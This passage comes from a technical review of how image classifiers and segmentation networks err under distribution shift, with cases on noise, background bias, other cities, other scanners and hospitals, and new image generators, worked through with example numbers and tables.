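Their theory explains this agreement only in part. In a simplified network with a single bias in the last layer, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It matches the training mix only if those examples have the same mix as the whole set. That is doubtful when one class is rare, because Lyu and colleagues found, in a different kind of classifier, that training pushed a larger share of the rare class than of the common class to the edge of the margin. The constant may therefore be less lopsided than the training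 mix.

Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to fool a network, were one exception. They produced larger features than ordinary images and moved the predictions away from the constant. The other exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, made it estimate higher and higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

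The age example shows how degradation can bias errors in one direction. If a disturbance resembles a feature of the target, it can raise the target score even as it makes the image harder to read. Speckle noise could plausibly cause false positives in the same way in a network that detects small bright spots in scans.

### Which way a constant prediction errs

Where predictions do revert to a constant, the training mix and the threshold determine the direction of error. Suppose the log-odds of target are

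a − b = c + r × s,

where *c* comes from the biases, *s* is the evidence in a clear image, and *r* falls from 1 to 0 as the image gets stranger. At r = 0, only *c* remains, and for a network trained with cross-entropy it equals log(π / (1 − π)), where π is the share of targets in training. The table follows a target that has log-odds of 3, or a probability of 0.95, when the image is clear.

| Share of targets in training | c | Network misses the target when r falls below |
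|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | never |
| 10% | −2.2 | 0.42 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 0.60 |

With balanced classes, shrinkage moves every score towards the threshold but none across it. Some other disturbance has to change the decision, and this argument gives no reason to expect more errors in one direction than the other. When the target is rare, shrinkage alone produces misses, while background images that were correctly classified remain so. If 90% of the training images contained the target, shrinkage would, by the same reasoning, produce false positives instead.

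When the target is rare, a network that reverted completely would never flag anything, so it would miss every target and raise no false alarms, whereas false alarms usually outnumber misses at low prevalence.

The constant depends on the class mix in training after any resampling. If a developer oversamples a rare disease until it makes up half of every batch, the constant also becomes one half. On images very unlike the training images, such a network should have no built-in tendency to miss the disease.

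The extension to segmentation is an inference, because Kang and colleagues tested no networks that label pixels. If the same drift occurs at each pixel, the constant should be the best single probability for all pixels, and it depends on the loss. Suppose that 0.5% of the pixels in every training patch are target:

- For cross-entropy, the best constant is 0.005, so the mask is empty at a threshold of 0.5.
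- For soft Dice, a constant output *p* scores 2pπ / (p + π), which keeps rising until p = 1. The best blind guess is to mark the whole image. This scores only about 0.01, but an empty mask scores 0.
- For the sum of the two losses, the best constant is about 0.007, so the mask is again empty.

Segmenters trained with cross-entropy, or with the sum of cross-entropy and soft Dice, should therefore under-segment scans that differ enough from the training scans, while those trained with soft Dice alone might mark far too much. But a segmenter can learn where in an image the target usually lies, so its output on an uninformative scan may differ between the centre and the edges. Feeding increasingly degraded scans to networks trained with each loss would test these predictions.

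### Making abstention the fallback

Kang and colleagues also used the drift to make a classifier more cautious. They let it abstain and set a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained the network to predict the reward for each option rather than class probabilities, with squared error as the loss. The classifier then picks the option with the highest predicted reward.

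For this loss, the best blind guess is the average reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, any given label is right 10% of the time, so its average reward is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

The average reward for abstaining is 0. As images become stranger and the predictions approach these constants, abstaining becomes the best option. On familiar images, a network that predicts rewards accurately gives a label whenever its chance of being right exceeds 80%, because at 80% the expected reward for labeling is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0, the same as for abstaining.

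Kang and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary classifier on four image data sets. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift grew, the reward-predicting network abstained more often, while the ordinary classifier almost never abstained and its rewards kept falling. Kang and colleagues also built a reference classifier that had the unfair advantage of being calibrated on the shifted images themselves. The reward-predicting network came much closer to this reference than the ordinary classifier did. Kang and colleagues do not claim that their method is the best way to abstain.

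The same method could make a particular label the fallback. Suppose that 10% of training images contain the target. The penalty is 20 for clearing a target, 1 for flagging a background image, and 0 for a correct answer. The average penalty is then 2 for clearing an image and 0.9 for flagging it, so the network should flag very strange images. This would not protect against the exceptions, because adversarial images and misleading noise move predictions away from the constant.

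### Heavy noise and favourite answers

Experiments with noisy photographs show that networks can also favor a category in a way that the mix of categories in the training images does not explain. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks on twelve kinds of altered photographs. The people and the networks chose among 16 categories, such as dog, car and bottle, which were equally common in the test images.

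To measure whether the answers favoured some categories, they computed the entropy

H = −Σ q_k log₂ q_k,

where q_k is the share of answers that name category *k*. If all 16 categories are equally common among the answers, the entropy is 4 bits. It is 1 bit if the answers split evenly between two categories, and 0 if every answer is the same. The measure needs only the answers, but it indicates bias only if the test images are themselves balanced.

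As image quality fell, people still spread their answers fairly evenly across categories, but all three networks' answers became concentrated in a few. ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network, classified almost every image with strong uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, as "bottle". With phase noise, which scrambles the positions of the patterns that make up an image, it assigned the labels "dog" and "bird" disproportionately often.

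*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, gives more detail on uniform noise. The table shows accuracy without noise and with a noise width of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| | No noise (%) | Noise width 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 |
| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 |

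At a width of 0.6 or more, AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle" for nearly every image, so the entropy of their answers was close to 0. On a balanced test set, this produces false positives for bottles and misses for the other 15 categories. Removing the colour from the photographs lowered the networks' accuracy by 4.8 points on average, but their answers stayed evenly spread across the categories.

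Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the networks' answers do not converge to the training mix, which seems to contradict Kang and colleagues. Part of the difference lies in the measures, because a network's probabilities can be very close to a constant prediction while its answers strongly favor one category. Suppose a network gives "bottle" a probability of 7% and each of the 15 other categories 6.2% for every image. Its distance from an even mix is 0.0005, but it always answers "bottle", so the entropy of its answers is 0.

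This does not fully explain why the networks answered "bottle" under uniform noise. They had learned 1,000 fine-grained classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds, and the researchers in the 2018 study added up the probabilities of all the classes within each category. A network that had reverted to the training mix would therefore have answered "dog". Uniform noise seems to be another exception to the drift, at least for these older networks. The preference for dogs and birds under phase noise is easier to reconcile with the drift.

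Training a network on one kind of noise does little to prepare it for another. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on altered images and found that each outperformed people on the alteration it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise. Even networks trained on every alteration except one type of noise reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on that type, where chance is about 6%. The classes that networks chose most often also varied between networks and between alterations, so developers would have to test each combination to learn which classes the errors favour.

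### Objects on another class's background

Changing the background makes the direction of the errors more predictable. A network that has learned to treat grass as evidence of a cow is more likely to mistake another animal standing on grass for a cow.

The odds rule shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common in training, and that 95% of each appear on their usual background. A land background then favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. If the bird itself favours "waterbird" by 10 to 1, a network that combines the two correctly for its training data gives these probabilities:

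| Background | Odds of waterbird | Probability of waterbird |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 190 to 1 | 0.995 |
| Land | 10 to 19 | 0.34 |

If the link between bird and background no longer holds at a new site, the background carries no information and the correct probability is 0.91 in both cases. The network mislabels the waterbird on land even though most of the evidence in the bird itself supports the correct label.

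In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) developed an early test of how much classifiers rely on the background. They cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one test set, the new background came from an image of the same class, and in another it came from an image of a random class. Both sets contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures reliance on the background. They also found that networks could often classify images correctly from the background alone. To find out which way the networks err, researchers also need to check whether the wrong answers match the background, because the difference in accuracy does not show this.

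Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced the Waterbirds test in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It has only two classes, so a classifier that mislabels a bird on a mismatched background always chooses the class that matches the background. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that ordinary training gives 98.1% accuracy when the test images have the same mix as the training images, but 70.7% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports only 60% for the minority combinations.

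Which error is more common depends on which backgrounds are common in deployment. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of birds on their usual background and 30% of those on the other background, and a camera by a lake photographs 500 landbirds and 500 waterbirds. The classifier would label 150 landbirds as waterbirds and only 10 waterbirds as landbirds. In a forest, these numbers would be reversed. If waterbirds are the target, most errors would be false positives at the lake and misses in the forest.

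In this mechanism, the direction of the error depends on which class a background usually accompanies, and even a perfectly uniform background can produce either error. The mechanism Li and colleagues proposed for over-segmentation, by contrast, requires a varied background.

### Right region, wrong label

The same pull can affect classifiers that label every pixel, but it need not change the size of the mask. Achara and colleagues measured this on a version of Waterbirds with pixel labels, by sorting the true bird pixels into three groups:

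- correct: the network gives the pixel the right type of bird
- flipped: it gives the pixel the other type of bird
- missed: it labels the pixel as background

Achara and colleagues trained U-Nets on two sets of about 2,460 images, one with no link between bird and background and one with a 95% link. The two sets differed in size by no more than two images, and the balanced test set contained 2,568. They repeated the experiment with photographs of cats and dogs, linking cats to indoor scenes and dogs to outdoor ones. These photographs kept their original backgrounds, so pasting could not affect the results.

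The table shows the results for training with cross-entropy. The first figure in each cell is for training without a link, and the second is for training with a 95% link. The encoder is the part of the network that extracts features. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and MiT-B2 is a transformer.

| Images | Encoder | Correct (%) | Flipped (%) | Missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 91.6 → 83.4 | 5.7 → 12.6 | 2.6 → 4.0 |
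| Birds | MiT-B2 | 91.5 → 87.1 | 6.1 → 10.0 | 2.4 → 2.9 |
| Cats and dogs | ResNet-50 | 80.6 → 77.4 | 8.4 → 11.6 | 11.0 → 10.9 |
| Cats and dogs | MiT-B2 | 90.1 → 88.3 | 2.5 → 3.3 | 7.4 → 8.3 |

These averages include the birds on their usual backgrounds. In the first row, if nearly all the flips occurred on the mismatched half of the test images, about a quarter of the bird pixels in that half would have the wrong label.

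The link raised the share of flipped pixels by 4 to 7 percentage points in all eight bird comparisons, which covered four training methods and two encoders. Misses rose by at most 1.4 points. The evidence from cats and dogs is weaker, because flips rose in six of eight comparisons but fell in two, and misses were often at least as common as flips. With only 500 test photographs, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

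Of every 1,000 bird pixels in the first row, the network trained with the link labelled 834 correctly, 126 as the other type of bird and 40 as background. The network therefore labelled 960 of the 1,000 pixels as one type of bird or the other. The 126 flips don't change the size of the region it marked as bird, so they are neither over- nor under-segmentation of the bird. These shares cover only true bird pixels, so they don't measure whether the mask spilled into the background. But Achara and colleagues also measured the overlap of the whole bird region, ignoring the type, and found that it stayed comparatively stable.

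A flip that labels a waterbird pixel "landbird" is a miss for waterbirds and a false positive for landbirds. Whether the flips together produce a directional error therefore depends on what the user is looking for. For example, software that marks skin lesions as benign or malignant might outline every lesion correctly and still miss cancers, if it labels malignant lesions as benign whenever the surrounding skin looks like that of its benign training cases.

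The errors took this form because every image contained one of the two animals, so the background indicated which animal was present but not whether there was one. If the background indicated whether a target was present, relying on it should change the size of the mask. A segmenter trained on images where pedestrians appear mainly on pavements might miss a pedestrian on a motorway or mark a lamp post on a pavement as a person. This is an inference, because Achara and colleagues did not test such a link.

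They tested whether the background at test time was the only cause. When they kept the animal and replaced its surroundings with a flat average colour, networks trained with the link still tended to flip more pixels than those trained without it. The link had apparently also changed how the networks processed the animal itself, so removing the background after training would not undo all the harm. When they kept the background and covered the animal instead, the effect of the link was larger.

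A flat colour is itself an unfamiliar background, and an animal covered with it still leaves a visible outline. With the bird covered, the networks' masks still overlapped the bird region by about 80% or more. Achara and colleagues take this as evidence that the surroundings suffice to locate the bird, but a simpler explanation is that the networks detected the bird-shaped patch of colour. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses three neutral backgrounds for its cut-out objects (black, white and patterned noise), which makes it easier to see whether a result depends on the choice of fill.

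Two training methods meant to reduce reliance on context made little difference. One gave more weight to the combinations of bird and background with the highest loss, and the other replaced parts of the background with pieces of other images. With the ResNet-50 encoder, each reduced the share of flipped pixels under the 95% link only from 12.6% to 11.7%.

### Pretrained models

The networks in these tests learned the link between object and scene from a data set that researchers had deliberately skewed. Large pretrained models learn from far more varied images, but they also pick up such links. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can classify an image without training on the task by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible classes. SigLIP is a similar model from Google with a different training loss.

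The clearest evidence of which way classifiers err comes from *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025), which tests both kinds of model on frames that show a person performing one action against the background of another. The models choose among 400 actions. CLIP named the person's action in 4.3% of frames and the background's action in 15.1%, and the newer SigLIP2 gave similar results. When the background came from a weather forecast, 89.1% of the answers were "presenting weather forecast" and only 3.6% named the person's action. Backgrounds had the most influence when they were distinctive and nearly always went with one action. Most of CLIP's answers over the whole set named neither action, so the background explains only some of its errors.

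Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, ran a more controlled test on two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP. They placed each of the 5,794 birds in the Waterbirds test set on four backgrounds, keeping its position and size the same, for a total of 23,176 images. Moving birds from a mismatched background to their usual type raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons, and moving them the other way lowered it in all 12. None of the models had trained on Waterbirds, so the link between bird and background must have come from their general training.

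As a control, Sahoo and colleagues also replaced land backgrounds with other land and water backgrounds with other water. For OpenAI's CLIP, changing the type of background moved the difference between the two class logits 1.67 times as much as changing the background within the same type. The type of background therefore matters, but a new background of the same type also moves the scores considerably. Traces of cutting and pasting may contribute to both effects.

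The background also affected how confident the models were, even when their answers were right. This weakens the common safeguard of letting a classifier abstain when its top two logits are close. With a threshold meant to let it classify 80% of images, OpenAI's CLIP classified 80.3% overall but 13.3 points fewer in the combination of bird and background where it abstained most. Its error rate on the images it classified was 9.8% overall and 28.1% in the worst combination. A larger OpenAI model was more accurate, but the share of images it classified varied more between combinations, whereas that share varied less in larger models of the other version of CLIP.

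Unedited photographs give similar results. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs showing animals in their usual habitats and the same species elsewhere, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP's accuracy drops significantly on the unusual backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) groups CLIP's answers by background and finds that railway tracks strongly bias it towards "locomotive" and "bullet train", even when the object in the image is unrelated to trains.

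*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) shows that an object's usual context can raise CLIP's score for that object even when the object is absent. This is more relevant to false positives than mistaking one bird for another, because the correct answer is "none". It suggests that a detector may raise false alarms in places where its target is usually present, but a higher score causes an error only if it crosses the threshold.

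Some systematic errors toward a particular wrong class are hard to anticipate. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to create minivans in many combinations of settings and appearance, then searched for combinations that an ordinary classifier often assigned to one particular wrong class. One network classified minivans in one such combination as snowplows unusually often, while different networks classified minivans in other combinations as pickups or police vans. The method can find rare errors before deployment, but it relies on the generator to draw a recognisable minivan every time.

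Models that answer questions about images in words are also affected. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five of them on counting features of familiar subjects in images altered to make the usual answer wrong. Removing the background raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points and lowered the share of usual answers by 41 points. The task was counting, so the result is only indirect evidence about classification.

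Removing the background often improves accuracy. In *Segment to Recognize Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) used other models to find the object before classifying it. On photographs with unusual backgrounds, cropping the image to the object raised accuracy by 5.5 points. Combining separate predictions from the object and the background raised it by 8 points.

The combination can do better because backgrounds also contain useful information. Janouskova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a classifier that used only the background correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong. But they describe another classifier that confidently identified a mushroom species from a picture with the mushroom removed, probably because a training photograph showed a hand from almost the same viewpoint. They advise against eating a mushroom if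 the prediction from the mushroom itself is uncertain, however confident the prediction from the background is.

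## Tests on places and sources left out of training

Moving a classifier to a new place changes many things at once, whereas altered images isolate one change at a time. Researchers can test such a move by leaving a whole city or hospital out of training. In *ShadowTransfer*, Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) did this with aerial photographs of Chicago, Miami and Phoenix, in which human annotators had checked the shadow masks of 4,500 image patches. The researchers trained networks on 450 patches from two of the cities and tested them on 150 patches from the third. For comparison, they trained the same types of network on 450 patches from the test city.

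Leaving out the test city lowered mean intersection over union, an overlap score averaged over shadow and background, by between 3.5 and 7.8 points for four types of network on the sharper images. Training on 900 patches instead of 225 narrowed the gap by only 0.8 points, so memorising too few training shadows can explain little of it. Like Dice, the score does not show whether the networks marked too much shadow or too little.

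### Faded shadows

To find the direction, Mittal and colleagues looked at true shadow pixels and true background pixels separately. For shadow pixels, the measure works as follows:

1. Rank an image's true shadow pixels by *p*, the network's probability of shadow.
2. Keep the top 10% and compute the share that the network labels wrongly. Repeat for the top 15%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
3. Plot the error rate against the share kept, and take the area under the curve.
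4. Subtract the area for the network trained in the test city.

The area for background pixels is calculated in the same way, with pixels ranked by 1 − p. Over 63 comparisons (three types of network, seven training methods and three cities), the area rose by an average of 0.136 on shadow pixels and 0.006 on background pixels. The rise was larger on shadow pixels in 55 of the 63 comparisons.

These areas depend only on how many pixels the network gets wrong. Within the true shadow pixels, the correct ones are exactly those with *p* above 0.5, so the ranking puts all of them ahead of the misses. If the network misses a share *m*, the error is zero until the share kept, *c*, exceeds 1 − m, and from there it is 1 − (1 − m)/c. The area is then approximately

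m + (1 − m) log(1 − m).

| Share of pixels labelled wrongly | Area |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00005 |
| 3% | 0.0005 |
| 20% | 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.23 |

The rise of 0.136 is therefore good evidence that misses increased. The 0.006 figure is much weaker evidence that false positives did not increase, because for small error rates the area is only about half the square of the rate. Even a small rise in the false positive rate can add many errors, since shadows cover at most 8.6% of the pixels in any of the three cities. Suppose that 8,000 of 100,000 pixels are shadow, and that in a new city the miss rate rises from 20% to 40% and the false positive rate from 1% to 3%. There would be 1,600 extra misses and 1,840 extra false positives, but the area would rise by 0.07 on shadow and only 0.0004 on background.

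Mittal and colleagues conclude that the networks become less confident in true shadows and do not mark false ones elsewhere. Their probability maps show this for a few example images, and the logits give some further support. On correctly marked shadow pixels, the logit fell by an average of 0.85, which would lower a probability of 0.9 to 0.79 and one of 0.6 to 0.39. On false positives it fell by only 0.15. The networks therefore did not become more confident in their false positives, but these averages don't show how many false positives they made.

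The only available count of false positives comes from the test with Chicago left out of training. MAMNet, a convolutional network designed for shadows, wrongly marked 201,000 pixels as shadow across the 150 test patches, or about 1% of the area. These errors were rare, but they still covered at least a tenth as much area as the true shadows. The increase in misses is well supported, but there is less evidence that false positives stayed constant.

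The predicted probability of shadow sometimes falls without crossing the threshold that would change the label. If a shadow pixel's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.55, its label is still correct, but its cross-entropy rises from 0.01 to 0.60. When Mittal and colleagues measured cross-entropy instead of the error rate, it rose by 0.315 on shadow pixels.

### The cut-off that restores accuracy

Mittal and colleagues also calculated what share of shadow pixels had to be set aside, starting with the least confident, for the error on the rest to match that of the network trained in the test city. A match was possible in 59 of the 63 comparisons, and the four exceptions were all in Phoenix. The median share set aside was 25%, or 40% in Phoenix.

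The cut-off also gives a rough idea of how much sensitivity the networks lost. If the local network misses a share *m* and the transferred one misses *m′*, their errors match when the share kept is

c = (1 − m′) / (1 − m),

which is the ratio of their sensitivities. Keeping 75% of the pixels therefore means that the transferred network found about three quarters as much shadow as the local one, for instance 60% instead of 80%. The relation is exact for a single image but only approximate for errors averaged over many.

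This is of limited use in practice, because ranking the true shadow pixels on their own requires labels. A user without labels has to rank all pixels together, by the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. A shadow pixel with a probability of 0.05 then looks like confident background, so it stays in the mask as a miss. Mittal and colleagues chose a cut-off using only images from the training cities, and it lowered the shadow error in all nine cases they tried. But they again measured the error on true shadow pixels, where, as they acknowledge, dropping the lowest-ranked ones cannot raise it, so the test could show only how much the error fell.

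A simpler remedy, matching the brightness of the test images to that of the training cities, lowered accuracy in all nine cases. False positives rose in five cases and fell in four. In Chicago, MAMNet had been missing shadows before the adjustment. Afterward it wrongly marked 15.4 million pixels as shadow, 76 times as many as before and about 70% of the test area.

### Buildings and a second set of shadows

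Shadows are defined by darkness, so the tendency to miss them in new places might not extend to other objects. Mittal and colleagues therefore trained MAMNet to mark buildings in aerial photographs of Austin, Chicago and Vienna, again leaving out one city at a time. The error rose more on buildings than on background in all three cities. Their reported p-value of 0.016 combines these results with three from the shadow data. By chance, the three building results alone would all go in this direction one time in eight.

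In Vienna, calibration error rose by 0.034 on pixels the networks labelled as building and by 0.138 on pixels they labelled as background. The pattern was reversed for shadows, where it had risen by 0.064 on pixels labelled as shadow and not at all on those labelled as background. Mittal and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much of the image the target covers. This is plausible, because a network that misses an extra 20% of a target filling 8% of the image wrongly labels an extra 1.6% of the image as background, compared with 6% if the target fills 30%. Good calibration on the background may therefore only reflect how little of the image the target covers.

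They also repeated the shadow test on S-EO, a collection of satellite images, using Omaha, Jacksonville and San Diego. The shadow masks in S-EO are computed from elevation models and the position of the sun, without an annotator. The error rose more on shadow than on background in all 12 combinations of network and city, and the difference was significant in eight. But the background probabilities also shifted in ten of the 12, so the change is not always confined to the target.

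The 63 comparisons are also weaker evidence than 63 independent ones would be, because they come from only three cities, photographed in a single autumn. Six of the seven training methods were meant to improve transfer, and most of them made it worse. Ordinary training had the second-smallest rise in shadow error, so the average rise of 0.136 is larger than users should expect from a network trained the ordinary way.

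### White-matter lesions on other scanners

Hospital studies can report false detections more directly, because doctors count lesions as well as pixels. *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation* (Preložnik and Špiclin, 2026) used 40 MRI scans from two scanners to develop networks that mark lesions in the brain's white matter. It tested them on 60 other scans from the same scanners and 103 scans from three other collections (MSSEG, MSLJ and ISBI).

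They report sensitivity and Dice, from which the volume ratio follows:

predicted volume / true volume = 2 × sensitivity / Dice − 1.

The table gives the results for nnU-Net with its default settings. A detection counts as false if it has little or no overlap with any lesion the annotators marked. The volume ratios are again approximate.

| Test scans | Lesion volume found (%) | Predicted / true volume | Lesions found (%) | Detections that were false (%) |
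|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scanners | 78.5 | 1.03 | 67.9 | 21.0 |
| MSSEG | 47.9 | 0.63 | 61.9 | 28.1 |
| MSLJ | 40.3 | 0.54 | 38.9 | 15.1 |
| ISBI | 47.7 | 0.57 | 54.3 | 15.4 |

Misses rose on all three new collections, and the volume the network marked fell from about the right amount to little more than half of it. The share of detections that were false rose on MSSEG and fell on the other two.

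The new collections differed from the training data in disease and annotation as well as in scanners. The training lesions were vascular, whereas those in the new collections came from multiple sclerosis. Each collection also had its own annotators and rules.

Another 50 scans come closer to isolating the effect of the scanner, because they belong to the same collection as the training scans but were made on three scanners not used in training. Preložnik and Špiclin tested only their modified versions of nnU-Net on them. The version they went on to use found 81.4% of the lesion volume, compared with 81.0% on the familiar scanners, but its false detections rose from 26.2% to 31.3% and its volume ratio from about 1.10 to 1.28. With the disease and the collection held constant, new scanners led to more over-segmentation and no loss of sensitivity. Preložnik and Špiclin had used these 50 scans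 to choose this version, so its results may overstate how well it works on new scanners, but all nine versions they list found between 77% and 86% of the lesion volume.

The modification, called unlearning, is meant to remove traces of the scanner from the network's features. Small classifiers attached to the network learn to tell from these features which scanner produced a scan. Whenever they succeed for long enough, a training step changes the features to make the classifiers fail.

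The next table shows roughly how many lesions each of three networks missed, and how many false detections it made, for every 100 lesions that the annotators marked. If a network finds a share *s* of the lesions and a share *f* of its detections are false, it makes about 100 × s × f / (1 − f) false detections.

| Test scans | Default: missed / false | No augmentation: missed / false | Unlearning: missed / false |
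|---|---|---|---|
| Same scanners | 32 / 18 | 32 / 43 | 28 / 25 |
| MSSEG | 38 / 24 | 37 / 136 | 30 / 44 |
| MSLJ | 61 / 7 | 63 / 34 | 52 / 18 |
| ISBI | 46 / 10 | 50 / 27 | 43 / 15 |

Training without data augmentation more than doubled the false lesions on every collection but barely affected the misses. The default network had more misses than false lesions on every collection. Without augmentation, the network had far more false lesions than misses on MSSEG, but still had more misses on MSLJ and ISBI. A developer who tested this network on only one collection could be wrong about which error is more common on the others.

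The network with unlearning found more lesions than the one with default settings on all four sets of scans, but it also reported more false ones on each. The abstract's claim that the method limits false detections therefore holds only in comparison with some of the other networks. On MSSEG, the direction of error depends on whether one counts lesions or measures their volume. The network with unlearning reported more false lesions than it missed real ones, but the volume it marked was about 23% too small.

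### Lesions that annotators left unmarked

Preložnik and Špiclin judged that many of the extra false positives were plausible lesions that the annotators had not marked. If they were lesions, the network detected them correctly and the error was in the reference mask.

Such omissions can reverse the apparent direction of error. Suppose a patient has 25 lesions, and the annotators mark the 20 clear ones but leave out the five faint ones. A network finds 18 of the clear lesions and four of the faint ones, and also marks one spot of healthy tissue.

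| Judged against | Missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| The annotators' 20 lesions | 2 | 5 |
| All 25 lesions | 3 | 1 |

The effect is largest in patients with few lesions. If the annotators marked one lesion and overlooked another, and the network finds both, half of its detections count as false.

Conversely, if the annotators of the training scans ignored faint lesions, the network learns to ignore them too. Its sensitivity then falls at a hospital where annotators include them, even if the scans look the same. A change in annotation rules can therefore look like a shift towards either false positives or missed lesions, depending on which annotators marked more lesions.

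Unmarked lesions may not explain most of the extra detections in this study. The researchers who built the network judged the detections themselves, and a blinded reading by independent experts would carry more weight. Annotators also probably overlook mainly small lesions, yet the network with unlearning had a higher share of false detections than the default one at every lesion size.

Preložnik and Špiclin also argue that the false detections must be small because the total volume error fell. But both networks marked too little volume on the new collections, so adding false detections of any size up to the shortfall would reduce the volume error.

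### Stroke lesions at other hospitals

*ISLA* (Roca, Daouairi and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems on scans of 590 patients from hospitals in northern France, taken in the first hours of a stroke, before treatment. Other groups had already trained three of the systems (DeepISLES, PAT and DAGMNet). Roca and colleagues trained the other three (nnU-Net, ISLA and ISLA-MT) on 1,515 public scans. ISLA is their own system, and ISLA-MT is a version of it that also learned from 1,505 unlabelled scans from the French hospitals.

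The table gives medians over the 590 patients. The last column divides one median by another, so it is only a guide.

| System | Sensitivity (%) | Precision (%) | Sensitivity / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepISLES | 60.6 | 86.5 | 0.70 |
| PAT | 82.0 | 76.8 | 1.07 |
| DAGMNet | 80.4 | 74.9 | 1.07 |
| nnU-Net | 88.0 | 74.0 | 1.19 |
| ISLA | 86.0 | 76.4 | 1.13 |
| ISLA-MT | 89.1 | 74.3 | 1.20 |

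On the same scans and against the same masks, DeepISLES mostly missed lesion tissue, while the other five models tended to mark too much. The hospital alone therefore isn't enough to predict which way a model will err at a new site.

DeepISLES may have done poorly because many of its training scans showed strokes at a later stage, when lesions are easier to see. But this cannot be the whole reason, because PAT was trained on the same public collection and still found 82% of the lesion volume in the typical patient. DeepISLES combines three networks by majority vote, but that cannot fully explain the result either, since each network also did poorly on its own.

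The training loss affected the balance between sensitivity and precision. ISLA averages the outputs of eight networks, four trained with Dice plus cross-entropy and four with the Unified Focal Loss, which is designed for rare targets. Roca and colleagues tested each half separately. Using only the Dice and cross-entropy networks raised sensitivity and lowered precision, while using only the focal-loss networks did the reverse. When the researchers ranked patients by how much precision changed under Dice plus cross-entropy, decreases made up about 93% of the total rank. Precision therefore fell very consistently, but this figure doesn't measure how far it fell.

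The theoretical results on losses concerned images like those used in training, but here the choice of loss also shifted the balance between misses and false positives at new hospitals. Learning from unlabelled local scans also made the system predict positives more often, raising sensitivity from 86.0% to 89.1% and lowering precision from 76.4% to 74.3%.

Roca and colleagues mapped where in the brain the errors occurred. DAGMNet's false positives clustered near air-filled spaces, where MRI images are often distorted. Uneven brightness caused the false positives that PAT, DAGMNet and nnU-Net produced at the upper back of the brain. Many of the lesions missed deep in the brain and in its upper left part were faint and patchy. The same set of scans contained both artefacts that resembled lesions and lesions that were hard to see, so whether a system leaned towards false positives or misses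 depended on how it handled both.

Differences between annotators can explain only part of these errors, because two radiologists who independently marked 28 of the scans agreed with each other more closely than any system agreed with the reference. The study doesn't report sensitivity or precision on scans from the training sources, so it can't show how much of each system's tendency toward one type of error was present before the change of hospitals. The lesions at the French hospitals were also about twice as large as those in the training collections.

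### Fake images from new generators

Detectors of AI-generated images face an unfamiliar source each time a new image generator appears. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha and colleagues (2023) reported that detectors missed most fakes from unfamiliar kinds of generator, labelling them as real. They suggested that such a detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training set and treats any image without those traces as real.

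The detector has learned to recognize traces that mark an image as fake, but little that independently marks one as real. So a fake without the familiar traces gets the same score as a photograph. Real photographs never had those traces, so the detector's performance on them hardly changes, and nearly all the new errors are fakes classified as real.

The direction of error would change if the detector had learned a feature of the real images instead. If all the real training images were compressed photographs and all the fakes were uncompressed, the detector could treat compression as a sign that an image is real, and it would then flag uncompressed real photographs as fakes.

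The 2023 result illustrates a mechanism, but it covers only the generators and detectors of that time, so it can't be used to estimate how often 2026 detectors miss new fakes.

### What the cases share

Where misses rose or made up most of the errors, the targets usually differed from those in training. The shadows were in another city, the white-matter lesions came from another disease, many of the strokes that DeepISLES missed were at an earlier stage, and the fakes came from another kind of generator. False positives came more often from background features that resembled the target, such as the artefacts in the stroke scans. The 50 white-matter scans also fit this pattern, because only the scanners were known to have changed and the extra errors were false positives.

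These results suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a change in the target causes misses and new look-alikes in the background cause false positives. But the rule was drawn after the fact from a handful of studies, and the stroke data don't fully fit it. Although the early strokes were a change in the target, five of the six systems coped with them and marked slightly too much rather than too little.

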